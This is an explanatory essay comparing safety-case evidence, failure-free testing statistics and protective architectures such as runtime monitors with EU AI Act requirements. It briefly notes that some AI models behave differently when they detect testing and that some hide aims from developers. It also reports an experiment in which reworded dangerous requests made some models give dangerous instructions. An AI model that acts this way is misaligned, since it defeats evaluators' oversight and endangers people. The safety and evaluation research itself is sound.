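# Whether Safety Engineering Evidence Satisfies Regulatory Requirements for AI Systems

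## What safety evidence shows and what regulators ask for

Safety engineers look for ways a technical system could harm people, change its design or use to make that harm less likely or less severe, and collect evidence about the danger that remains. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have relied on this work for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to borrow from it. Legislatures have also started to write laws for AI. The broadest of these, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those in certain listed categories, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that wants to sell such a system in Europe has to find out whether it is safe and also show that it meets the law.

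A system's safety depends on the conditions in which it is used. A driverless car may be safe on the dry, wide streets of one city and unsafe on the icy streets of another. Compliance means that a system, or the company behind it, meets the requirements of a legal text. The car's certificates stay valid when its owner drives it to the icy city, but the car can stop complying if a legislature amends the text, even if nobody has changed the car.

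### Hazard, risk and the medicine bottle

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. If a bottle of painkillers is kept in a house with a small child, the tablets are the hazard, and the child opening the bottle and swallowing them is the hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A child-resistant cap lowers the probability, and selling fewer tablets per bottle lowers the severity. Engineers call the risk that remains after such measures the residual risk. In this example, some risk remains because some children will open the cap and some parents will leave it off.

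The AI Act's definition of risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, matches the one used in safety engineering, but the Act covers a wider range of harms. Safety engineers have mostly counted physical and environmental damage and, increasingly, some psychological harm. The Act adds harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, so an engineer's file can be thorough by professional standards and still omit harms the law covers.

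Some risk always remains, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for the risk may stop reducing it once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who makes the judgement. That judgement initially falls to the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

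Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of check. Verification tests whether a product meets its specification, and validation tests whether a product that meets its specification does what people need where they actually use it. A product can pass verification and still fail validation, as early child-resistant medicine caps did. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their history in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. American regulators at first required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to pass a test of child resistance. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled with the new caps too, and many who managed to open an aspirin bottle left it open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Years later, regulators adopted a standard that required both child resistance and easy opening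 by adults.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds the same confusion in AI development, where builders have assumed that a system is safe because it does what they intended. A system can follow a well-meant specification perfectly and still cause harm that the people who wrote it never considered. This is one reason engineers in several industries assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

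### Three ways to write a safety rule

The evidence a regulator accepts depends on how the rule is written. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. A design rule (they call it "technology-based") prescribes a technology or a way of working. For the medicine bottle, it might require a push-and-turn cap of a particular pattern. An outcome rule ("performance-based") sets a result that the company must reach or avoid and leaves the means to the company. It might allow the company to sell only containers that most small children fail to open in a test. A management rule requires the company to run a process for finding and controlling hazards. It might require the company to study how children get at its products and act on what it learns.

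The evidence that a system meets a design rule comes from inspection, which checks whether the prescribed feature is present. Article 14 of the AI Act contains something close to such a rule. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, as appropriate, to halt it safely through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. But a feature can be present and still fail to prevent harm. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, report that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify what she was, and that the human backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. An inspector would still have found a human driver and working controls. Article 14 also requires that overseers be in a position to understand the system's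 limits and to stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, but an overseer's alertness is much harder to inspect than a stop button.

A design rule can also target the wrong feature. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A developer could prove compliance by producing the list of inputs, but the model might still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race.

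For an outcome rule the evidence is a measurement, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the measurement represents real use. The caps failed on this point, and so did early air bags. American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average man, and bags that met the standard created additional risk for children and smaller adults. Cheating is a separate problem. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that kept emissions down during the official test, so its cars only appeared to comply. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, regulators learned of it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

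Management rules rely on documents such as plans, hazard analyses, monitoring records and audit reports. The best-studied example is the American food safety system HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Under HACCP, a food processor lists the hazards at each stage of production, picks the points where it can control them, sets its own limit for each point, and records whether it stays within the limit and what it does when it does not. Article 9 of the AI Act works in much the same way. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a provider can satisfy it while other kinds of risk remain.

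A company can meet a management rule with a plan that nobody uses. For example, the Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer examined requires companies to write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry it out. About 80 per cent of surveyed facilities still reported carrying out at least some of their projects. Safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a safety case is only a formality in approving a decision. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of company practice, uses "symbolic compliance" for governance structures and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing the risk.

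Coglianese and Lazer also show, with simple arithmetic, why a rational company might prefer not to look for hazards at all. Suppose that a hazard study has a 10 per cent chance of turning up an improvement worth $1 million to the company. The study is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will commission it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the study uncovers a danger which the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million. The expected value becomes

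0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000,

and the company does better by not looking. To change its mind, the expected penalty for skipping the study has to exceed $100,000 plus the cost of the study itself. Even then the company has a motive to leave out of its plan any hazard that is expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to notice. Management rules exist because companies know their own processes better than any official does, and the same knowledge makes it easy for them to keep a hazard quiet.

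Inspectors have had trouble closing that gap. In the early years of HACCP, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors once a year and examined one product line. In about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that did not meet the rule. Still, Coglianese and Crum cite studies linking management rules to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses, though they add that good results are never guaranteed.

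Coglianese and Lazer argue that design rules suit industries in which companies work alike and technology is stable, while outcome rules suit problems where the regulator can measure the result cheaply. Where neither type fits, a management rule may be the only practical option. Coglianese and Crum think this is true of most AI. They would still put an AI-assisted brake through the ordinary brake test, but they see no uniform test for a model that people use for coding, research and drafting. Actual laws mix the types. The AI Act bans some practices outright and requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but its core requirements for high-risk systems follow the management model. Much of the evidence that an AI regulator receives will therefore describe how a company works, and only indirectly how its system behaves.

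### Who has to prove what

Evidence about AI systems is often inconclusive, and when it is, the burden of proof determines which side loses. For example, if a company has tested its applicant-ranking program thoroughly on Germans but on hardly anyone else, nobody knows whether the program treats Portuguese applicants fairly.

If the program needs approval before sale, the company has to convince the regulator, and the gap in the evidence keeps the program off the Portuguese market. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) follows a scheme by the law professor Margot Kaminski, who classes licensing, like outright bans, as a precautionary tool based on avoiding unproven technologies. Approval lets the regulator see the company's reasoning early enough to question it, but it takes staff. Canada approved fish processors' HACCP plans in advance and the United States did not, which Coglianese and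 Lazer attribute to the FDA's more limited resources.

Under self-declaration, the company decides whether its own tests suffice. It carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure that demonstrates that a product meets its legal requirements, then signs a declaration and starts selling. It must keep documents that support the declaration, but an authority that doubts them has to find the product, examine it and show what is wrong. Official standards and guidance can shift the burden of proof further in favour of companies that follow them. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform, which the European Commission describes as leaving public authorities to disprove conformity. The FDA's guidance on HACCP plans has a similar effect, since a processor that chooses other controls has to establish scientifically that they are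 adequate. Guidance can also soften strict outcome rules. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance need only correct the failure for the future.

Under enforcement after harm, the program is already on sale, and the applicant must supply the missing evidence. A rejected candidate in Lisbon generally has to show that the program treated her unfairly and that she lost something by it, although some laws ease that task. Discussing social media and self-harm, Coglianese and Crum note how difficult it can be to establish a precise cause in any individual case. Compliance may not protect the company, however. The vehicle safety provisions of the U.S. Code state that meeting a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a carmaker can satisfy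 every standard and still lose in court. The three arrangements can also apply to one product in turn, with an approval or a declaration before sale and lawsuits afterwards.

### Four combinations

Because safety and compliance are separate matters, a system can be in any of four positions.

| | Safe in use | Unsafe in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | The system meets its legal requirements, and its residual risk is tolerable. | The system meets its legal requirements and still endangers people, like the early medicine caps. |
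| **Not compliant** | The residual risk is tolerable, but the provider has missed a requirement, perhaps only a document. | The system breaks a requirement and endangers people, the case that legislators chiefly have in mind. |

The AI Act has a separate procedure for each of the two mixed cases. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act and "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, must then require the company to remove the risk, and the company must correct every such system it has made available in the EU. The European Commission decides whether the national measure was justified. A company can therefore be made to correct a compliant system, but the authority must first discover the danger and make the case that it exists.

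Article 83 lists seven faults that the Act calls formal non-compliance, including a missing CE marking (the maker's sign that a product meets EU law), an incorrectly drawn up declaration of conformity, and a missing entry in the EU database. An authority can establish any of them without running the system. If the provider does not correct the fault, the authority must restrict the system or have it recalled or withdrawn, even if it is safe. The list also includes unavailable technical documentation, which has more bearing on safety than a missing mark because an authority will struggle to tell whether the system is dangerous without it.

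## How a safety case is built and how much its tests can prove

Technical documentation records which hazards a company listed, which tests it ran and what it changed afterwards. A safety case contains much of the same material and adds an argument, based on that material, that the system is acceptably safe. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

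### A safety case for a factory press

Suppose a factory worker lays each metal sheet by hand into a press that stamps it. The manufacturer has mounted a camera above the press. An image-recognition model processes the camera's images and stops the press when it detects a hand underneath.

The safety case starts with a top claim that must be either true or false: "The press is acceptably safe for stamping sheet metal in this factory." The context specifies what the claim covers, such as the model version, the lighting and the people who may work the press. The manufacturer must also define "acceptably" there. If 1,000 presses are in use and a hand is in the way of the falling tool once a month on each, the cameras have to detect 12,000 hands a year. If they miss one hand in 1,000, about twelve hands are crushed a year, compared with one in about 83 years if they miss one in 1,000,000.

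The engineers then break the top claim down by hazard and argue that the risk from each is acceptable, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe as best practice. The falling tool is one hazard of the press, and a sheet that slips and cuts someone is another. The engineers divide the sub-claim about the falling tool into three more: the model detects any hand under the press, the press stops in time once the model has detected one, and workers cannot easily switch the camera off.

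The argument is the reasoning for why these sub-claims are enough. The tool cannot reach the hand if the camera is on, the model detects the hand, and the press stops in time. The step from the separate hazards to the top claim is weaker because it works only if the engineers have thought of every serious hazard. They cannot prove this, so they record it as an assumption. The last part is the evidence, which consists of a report on 3,000 staged trials in which the camera never missed a dummy hand, measurements of the stopping time, and an inspection of the camera's housing.

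The engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. For example, the dummy hands may all have been bare, while many workers wear dark gloves, or the supplier of the image model may update it next month. For each defeater, the engineers can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the press, or narrow the context, such as by forbidding gloves. If they can do none of these, the defeater stays open.

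| Part of the safety case | In the press example | In Goal Structuring Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model detects any hand under the press | Rectangle, called a goal |
| Context | Model version, lighting, trained workers | Context box |
| Argument | If the camera is on, the model sees the hand and the press stops in time, the tool cannot reach it | Parallelogram, called a strategy |
| Assumption | The engineers have found every serious hazard | Oval marked "A" |
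| Evidence | Report on 3,000 staged trials | Circle, called a solution |

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a safety argument as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules. Arrows with solid heads connect a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context. The diagram may not contain loops, so a claim can never support itself. A small hollow diamond marks a claim that is not yet developed, which helps readers find the gaps quickly.

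The main alternative, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), has only the three elements in its name. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in CAE as a rule that connects what the engineers know or assume to the claim they want to establish. Adelard, a consultancy that works with CAE, puts the content of a safety case ahead of its notation. The GSN standard likewise states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument.

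### Where AI strains the method

Classical safety cases depend on a stable design. The designers specify what each part should do, the same input gives the same output, and once engineers have checked the system against its specification, the argument holds until the design changes. Lee and colleagues list several ways AI does not fit this pattern. Developers train a model on a simple objective and find out afterwards what it can do. Some of its behaviour appears only under conditions close to real use. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes, so it cannot freeze the version its safety case describes.

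Testers may also lack a correct answer to test against. Lee and colleagues apply their method to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, a task on which competent people can disagree. In such cases the safety argument is often comparative, which means showing that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. That helps only if somebody has measured the old process, and Lee and colleagues note that the systems used as baselines often never went through formal certification either. They offer reusable templates, including one for comparative arguments and one for models that change after release. The templates help a team identify which kind of argument it is making, but the strength of the argument still depends on the evidence.

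Feakins and colleagues reviewed the safety cases that AI safety researchers have proposed for the most capable models and found that they concentrate on the moment of release. In these cases, the developer tests the finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it may release the model. Aircraft engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and they treat the absence of crashes in testing as only one part of the evidence. For the press, the safety case would also explain which images the developer trained the model on and why the manufacturer chose to use a camera at all.

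They also criticize one published framework for supporting the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument. GSN allows a direct link from a claim to evidence, and that may be enough for a narrow claim, such as the stopping time of a press. But a set of failed hacking attempts supports the claim that the model failed those attempts, and concluding that it poses "no risk" takes several more steps. The GSN standard lists such "leaps of faith" as a common error.

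Feakins and colleagues begin their own example with two hazardous events: a model hides aims its developers do not share, and a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. They set out controls for each during development, at release and afterwards. The example draws its evidence from published research on various models, so it illustrates the structure of a safety case but does not show that any particular system is safe. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering may not work for such models, and that AI lacks the industry standards from which a carmaker would derive its detailed safety requirements.

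### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, doubts that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look hard enough for ways it is unsafe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she criticises safety cases, a term she reserves for arguments for why a system is safe. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe", she writes in the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, and it is always possible to produce supporting evidence. People trying to prove safety concentrate on the evidence that supports it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. An engineer who has to show that the camera detects hands will tend to test it with hands she expects it to detect. Leveson also cites the loss of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a badly flawed safety case, and concludes that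 regulators should not certify systems on the basis of such arguments.

Many defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a problem, and the disagreement is mostly about how to remedy it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they count confirmation bias among the credible objections.

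Leveson's remedy is to search for harm directly. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts model who or what controls each part of a system, then work out how that control could fail, including when no component has broken. She reports that an STPA study of an American missile defence system found so many scenarios for an accidental launch that the system's deployment and testing were delayed six months. In many of those scenarios, every component worked as intended. This is Leveson's account of her own method, but it is a good example of a danger that testing components one at a time would not find.

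A safety case can use such an analysis. If the engineers take their sub-claims from a list of hazards that someone else drew up, they have to address the unwelcome findings rather than choose only topics on which they have good news. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly concludes from Leveson's criticism that a good safety case also has to explain why the system may be unsafe. Some bias can still enter when the engineers decide that the list is complete.

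A safety case can also include the evidence against its own claim. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added symbols for challenges to an argument, and it particularly recommends that reviewers argue against a case as well as for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked AI safety case with a table of defeaters, each tied to the part of the argument it attacks. One defeater is that comparing an AI system with human abilities may understate the risk, because the system could use strategies that no human would. Another is that a step in the reasoning treated oversight arrangements as equivalent without evidence. The table marks that step as withdrawn, so readers can see that the search for defeaters changed the argument.

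Some of the defeaters in the table are still open. The paper treats an open defeater as a pointer to where more evidence or argument is needed, not as a sign that the case will fail. That is reasonable while a case is in draft. At release, however, someone has to decide which open defeaters are serious enough to block the release, and the provider's staff have an obvious interest in finding few serious. Feakins and colleagues describe a more radical option, a separate "risk case" that sets out the dangers. Some AI researchers want regulators to read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues report that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

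The remaining safeguard is challenge from outside. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, agrees with Leveson that confirmation bias matters, and replies that this is why British and Australian regulators of offshore oil and gas put so much weight on rigorously challenging every safety case. He also agrees that it is difficult to provide evidence that something is safe, but replies that prescriptive rules run into the same difficulty, since following them is in effect supposed to make a company safe. He found no source for Leveson's statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries that had adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil. Wilkinson is not neutral, because he helped develop the offshore regime at the British safety regulator after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. His argument for outside challenge also holds only where the regulator has enough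 skilled staff, and the American regulator whose fish inspectors visited once a year clearly did not.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson answered that a prescribed process avoids confirmation bias because the company cannot choose what it tells the regulator. A contributor to the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no such difference in practice, because companies present the same material for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to assessors of safety cases. Her answer also seems too optimistic about processes. An analyst who follows every step of a required hazard analysis still decides how long to look, and a company that fears an expensive discovery has a reason to stop early.

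### What a test without failures proves

The press manufacturer's main evidence is a run of 3,000 trials without a miss. Statistics can show fairly exactly what such a run proves.

Suppose the camera misses a hand with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The probability that it misses none in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a run without misses would take extraordinary luck. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

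p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer needs 2,995 clean trials, so its 3,000 are just enough, and at one trial every ten seconds they take a little over eight hours. A bound of 1 in 1,000,000 needs about 2,996,000 clean trials, which take 347 days at the same pace, running day and night. If there is one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the manufacturer needs about 4,740 trials to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

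The 95 per cent is the chance that the test rejects a camera that misses one hand in 1,000, not the chance that a camera which passes is safe. A camera with that failure rate will still pass the 2,995-trial test about once in every twenty attempts. This makes confirmation bias a practical problem. If a manufacturer tests twenty camera designs that all have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, and a safety case that reports only the successful run will look sound. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many tests the manufacturer ran as well as the result of the reported one.

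The same 3/n arithmetic, with miles as trials, gives very large numbers for cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared driverless cars with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) put the distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

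Aviation engineers had faced this problem long before. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would have to be tested for about ten billion hours on average, or more than 1.1 million years, before it failed once. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

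Testing still takes too long when engineers fix faults as they find them. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen as testers removed its first bugs. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common bugs first, so each remaining bug is rarer and takes longer to find.

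Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be shown to meet the aviation target in 16 days, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Similarly, a hand gets in the way of each press only once a month, but the manufacturer can stage this with a dummy hand every ten seconds. Someone also has to judge whether each result was correct. This is easy for the press, which either stopped or did not, but when an AI system scores bids for a contract, checking one answer may take an expert an afternoon.

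*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics to examine how much a company's other knowledge of its product can add to a test record. In this approach, an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and adjusts it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours, so they need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more. To expect a million hours after a test of only a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in a million hours before the test.

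A good track record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development team has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini accept that test results and a good record together are worth more than either alone, but the improvement is small compared with the gap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, while another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

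In a day, the press manufacturer can do enough testing to support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, but supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000,000 would take great effort. It could add a second safety device, but it can multiply the two failure rates only if the devices fail independently. If it needs the stricter figure, most of the support has to come from the rest of the safety case.

### When the calculation breaks down

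The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini applied the last condition to the RAND result in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He said the calculation holds if the car and the way people use it, including the roads and the pattern of driving, stay the same.

Suppose that one worker in ten wears dark gloves and that the camera misses one gloved hand in 100. Gloves alone then cause one miss in every 1,000 hands, which uses up the manufacturer's entire allowance. A test that used only bare dummy hands would not reveal this, however many trials it included. Testers also cannot easily correct for the difference afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that engineers could not calculate a program's failure rate in one environment from its rate in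 another. Testing some AI models is harder still, because they behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Trials that depend on each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose the manufacturer ran its 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, each with one dummy hand in one kind of light. If the camera always does equally well or badly throughout a session, the manufacturer effectively has 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Most real cases fall in between. A common approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same session. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the bound is about 1.1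 per cent.

A changed model also needs a new count of failure-free trials. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, though engineers usually hope that a repair leaves the program at least as good as before. They add that the only way to become confident in the repaired version seems to be to run it for a long time without failures. For the press, if the supplier updates the image model, the 3,000 clean trials might apply only to the camera as it was before the update. The manufacturer could argue that the update is too small to matter, but it would have to support that claim separately. The simplest solution is to forbid any update until the press has passed the test again with the updated model.

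### Crash tests and AI benchmarks

Regulators have long accepted evidence from a small number of tests, such as crash tests that destroy only a few cars. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that it is a mistake to treat AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in the same way. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds too, because physics explains how speed, acceleration and the car's construction affect the result. No comparable theory connects an AI model's answer to one question with its answer to another.

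To show how much wording matters, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark that counts a model as safe when it refuses such requests. They wrapped each request in 20 sets of instructions that differed slightly, for example in punctuation or capitalization, and gave every version to 11 models. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. Changing the wording shifted the safety score by at least 5 percentage points for most models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. Some models refused a request in one wording but gave dangerous instructions in another.

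Part of that spread could be chance, since twenty scores from the same model will rarely be identical. Stanovsky and colleagues tested for this and found significant differences in a median of 11 out of 45 pairs, where chance alone would produce about two. The effect is real, although most pairs did not differ measurably. The models were fairly small, and several were already old when the study appeared, so the percentages may differ for current ones. The experiment does show that the repeated questions are not independent. Each model gave 3,200 answers to only 160 underlying requests. If a model had refused every time, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been between 0.1 per cent, counting every answer as a separate trial, and 1.9 per cent, counting only the requests.

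The contrast with crash tests predates AI benchmarks. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers can build a bridge or a machine to withstand more stress than it will ever face, and then trust it under normal stress. Software generally has no comparable scale of stress. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, so a program that handles a difficult case may still fail on an easy one. Their argument and the 2025 experiment support each other well on this point.

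But physics helps with crash tests only where testers have thought to apply it. Engineers could have worked out the danger that early air bags posed to smaller people, but the official test did not require them to. A crash test therefore also relies on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement can be wrong.

A test can provide evidence about later behaviour without a theory of the model, so Stanovsky and colleagues also go too far if they mean that no test can. The 3/n rule requires trials that come from real use, but no theory of how a camera or a language model works. If a company draws a random sample of the requests people send to its model, it can use the failure rate in the sample to estimate the rate among all such requests, as long as the model and its users stay the same. A benchmark usually cannot support such an estimate, because its creators wrote or selected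 the questions. Random sampling also helps little against people who deliberately look for a wording that makes the model fail, since a failure rate of one in a million does not deter someone who can try a million wordings automatically.

For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a human expert oversee the system and that auditors check its real outputs, without relying on pre-release test scores. Such an audit avoids the main weakness of a benchmark because it draws its cases from real use, but it can begin only once people are using the system.

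## Matching a protective architecture to legal requirements

When testing cannot show that an AI component is safe enough by itself, engineers can design the rest of the system to reduce the harm from the component's mistakes. This design, called a protective architecture, might include a monitor, a limit, a spare controller or a person with a stop button. It changes what the engineers have to prove, because the AI may err more often than the whole system is allowed to, as long as the protection works when the AI errs.

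Suppose a town takes its drinking water from a river and disinfects it with chlorine. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and far too much makes people ill. The water utility buys an AI controller that sets the chlorine dose once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, based on the chlorine level in the treated water and the river's flow, temperature and cloudiness. A separate limit-checker, a short program with fixed rules and its own chlorine probe, compares each dose and the resulting chlorine level with set limits. If either is outside its limits, the checker disconnects the AI and a conventional controller takes over. This backup doses by a fixed formula and uses more chlorine than the AI, but engineers understand it well.

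### Ways to contain an AI component

The arrangement at the waterworks follows the Simplex pattern. A complex controller runs the plant as long as a simple monitor detects that the plant is within safe bounds. Otherwise, a simple controller takes over. This is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates and intervening before it does harm. The pattern is useful because engineers can argue that the plant is safe without anyone having to understand how the AI works. They have to show that the monitor detects dangerous states, that it switches early enough, and that the simple controller can recover from any state in which it may take over.

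It is easy to set the checker to switch too late. Suppose the chlorine level must never exceed 4 milligrams per litre, the AI's worst dose could raise it by 0.1 milligrams per litre a minute, and the probe and the backup together need 15 minutes to stop the rise. The level can climb another 1.5 milligrams per litre in that time, so the checker has to switch at 2.5. A checker set to 4 would detect every violation, but too late to prevent it. With the switch at 2.5, the AI can no longer use the range between 2.5 and 4, even on days when the river water requires it. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms: replacing an AI with a traditional system at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI, but limits what the AI can do.

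A predictive safety filter gives up less of that range. It uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast the effect of each proposed dose, and changes the dose only if the forecast falls outside the safe range. Engineers must then validate this model too, because a model that underestimates how fast chlorine builds up will let a dangerous dose through. Ullrich and colleagues note that such filters so far work with only some AI systems.

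A hard limit is cruder but much easier to validate. The utility can install a pump that is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, run it at full speed and measure the result. But the small pump does not protect against too little chlorine, or against a dose that is usually right but wrong for that day's conditions. After a storm, for example, the river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so the usual dose can leave germs alive.

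With diverse redundancy, two components of different design do the same job, and the plant acts only if they agree. The utility might run a second dosing model from another supplier, trained on other rivers. To validate the pair, engineers give both models the same inputs and count how often they err together. Separate test scores do not show how often this happens, because two models that each err once in 1,000 decisions may err during the same storms.

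A system can also fall back to a safe state, in which it can remain without harming anyone. A driverless car can pull over. The waterworks can close its outlet valve and supply the town from a storage tank for eight hours. The engineers have to show that the valve closes even in a power cut, and that staff can restore treatment before the tank runs dry, because losing the water supply would also endanger people.

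Human intervention is probably the hardest protection to validate. To support the claim that operators miss at most one alarm in 20, the utility needs 59 drills without a miss, and the operators should not know that these are drills. Operators also have to pick out real alarms among false ones. If the AI errs dangerously once in 1,000 decisions and the checker wrongly stops one harmless dose in 100, operators will get about 88 false alarms a year and nine real ones, and they will soon learn that most alarms are false.

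### When one cause defeats two protections

At an error rate of one in 1,000, the AI sets a dangerous dose about nine times a year. If the checker misses one dangerous dose in 100 and fails independently of the AI, a dangerous dose gets past it once in 100,000 decisions, or about once in eleven years.

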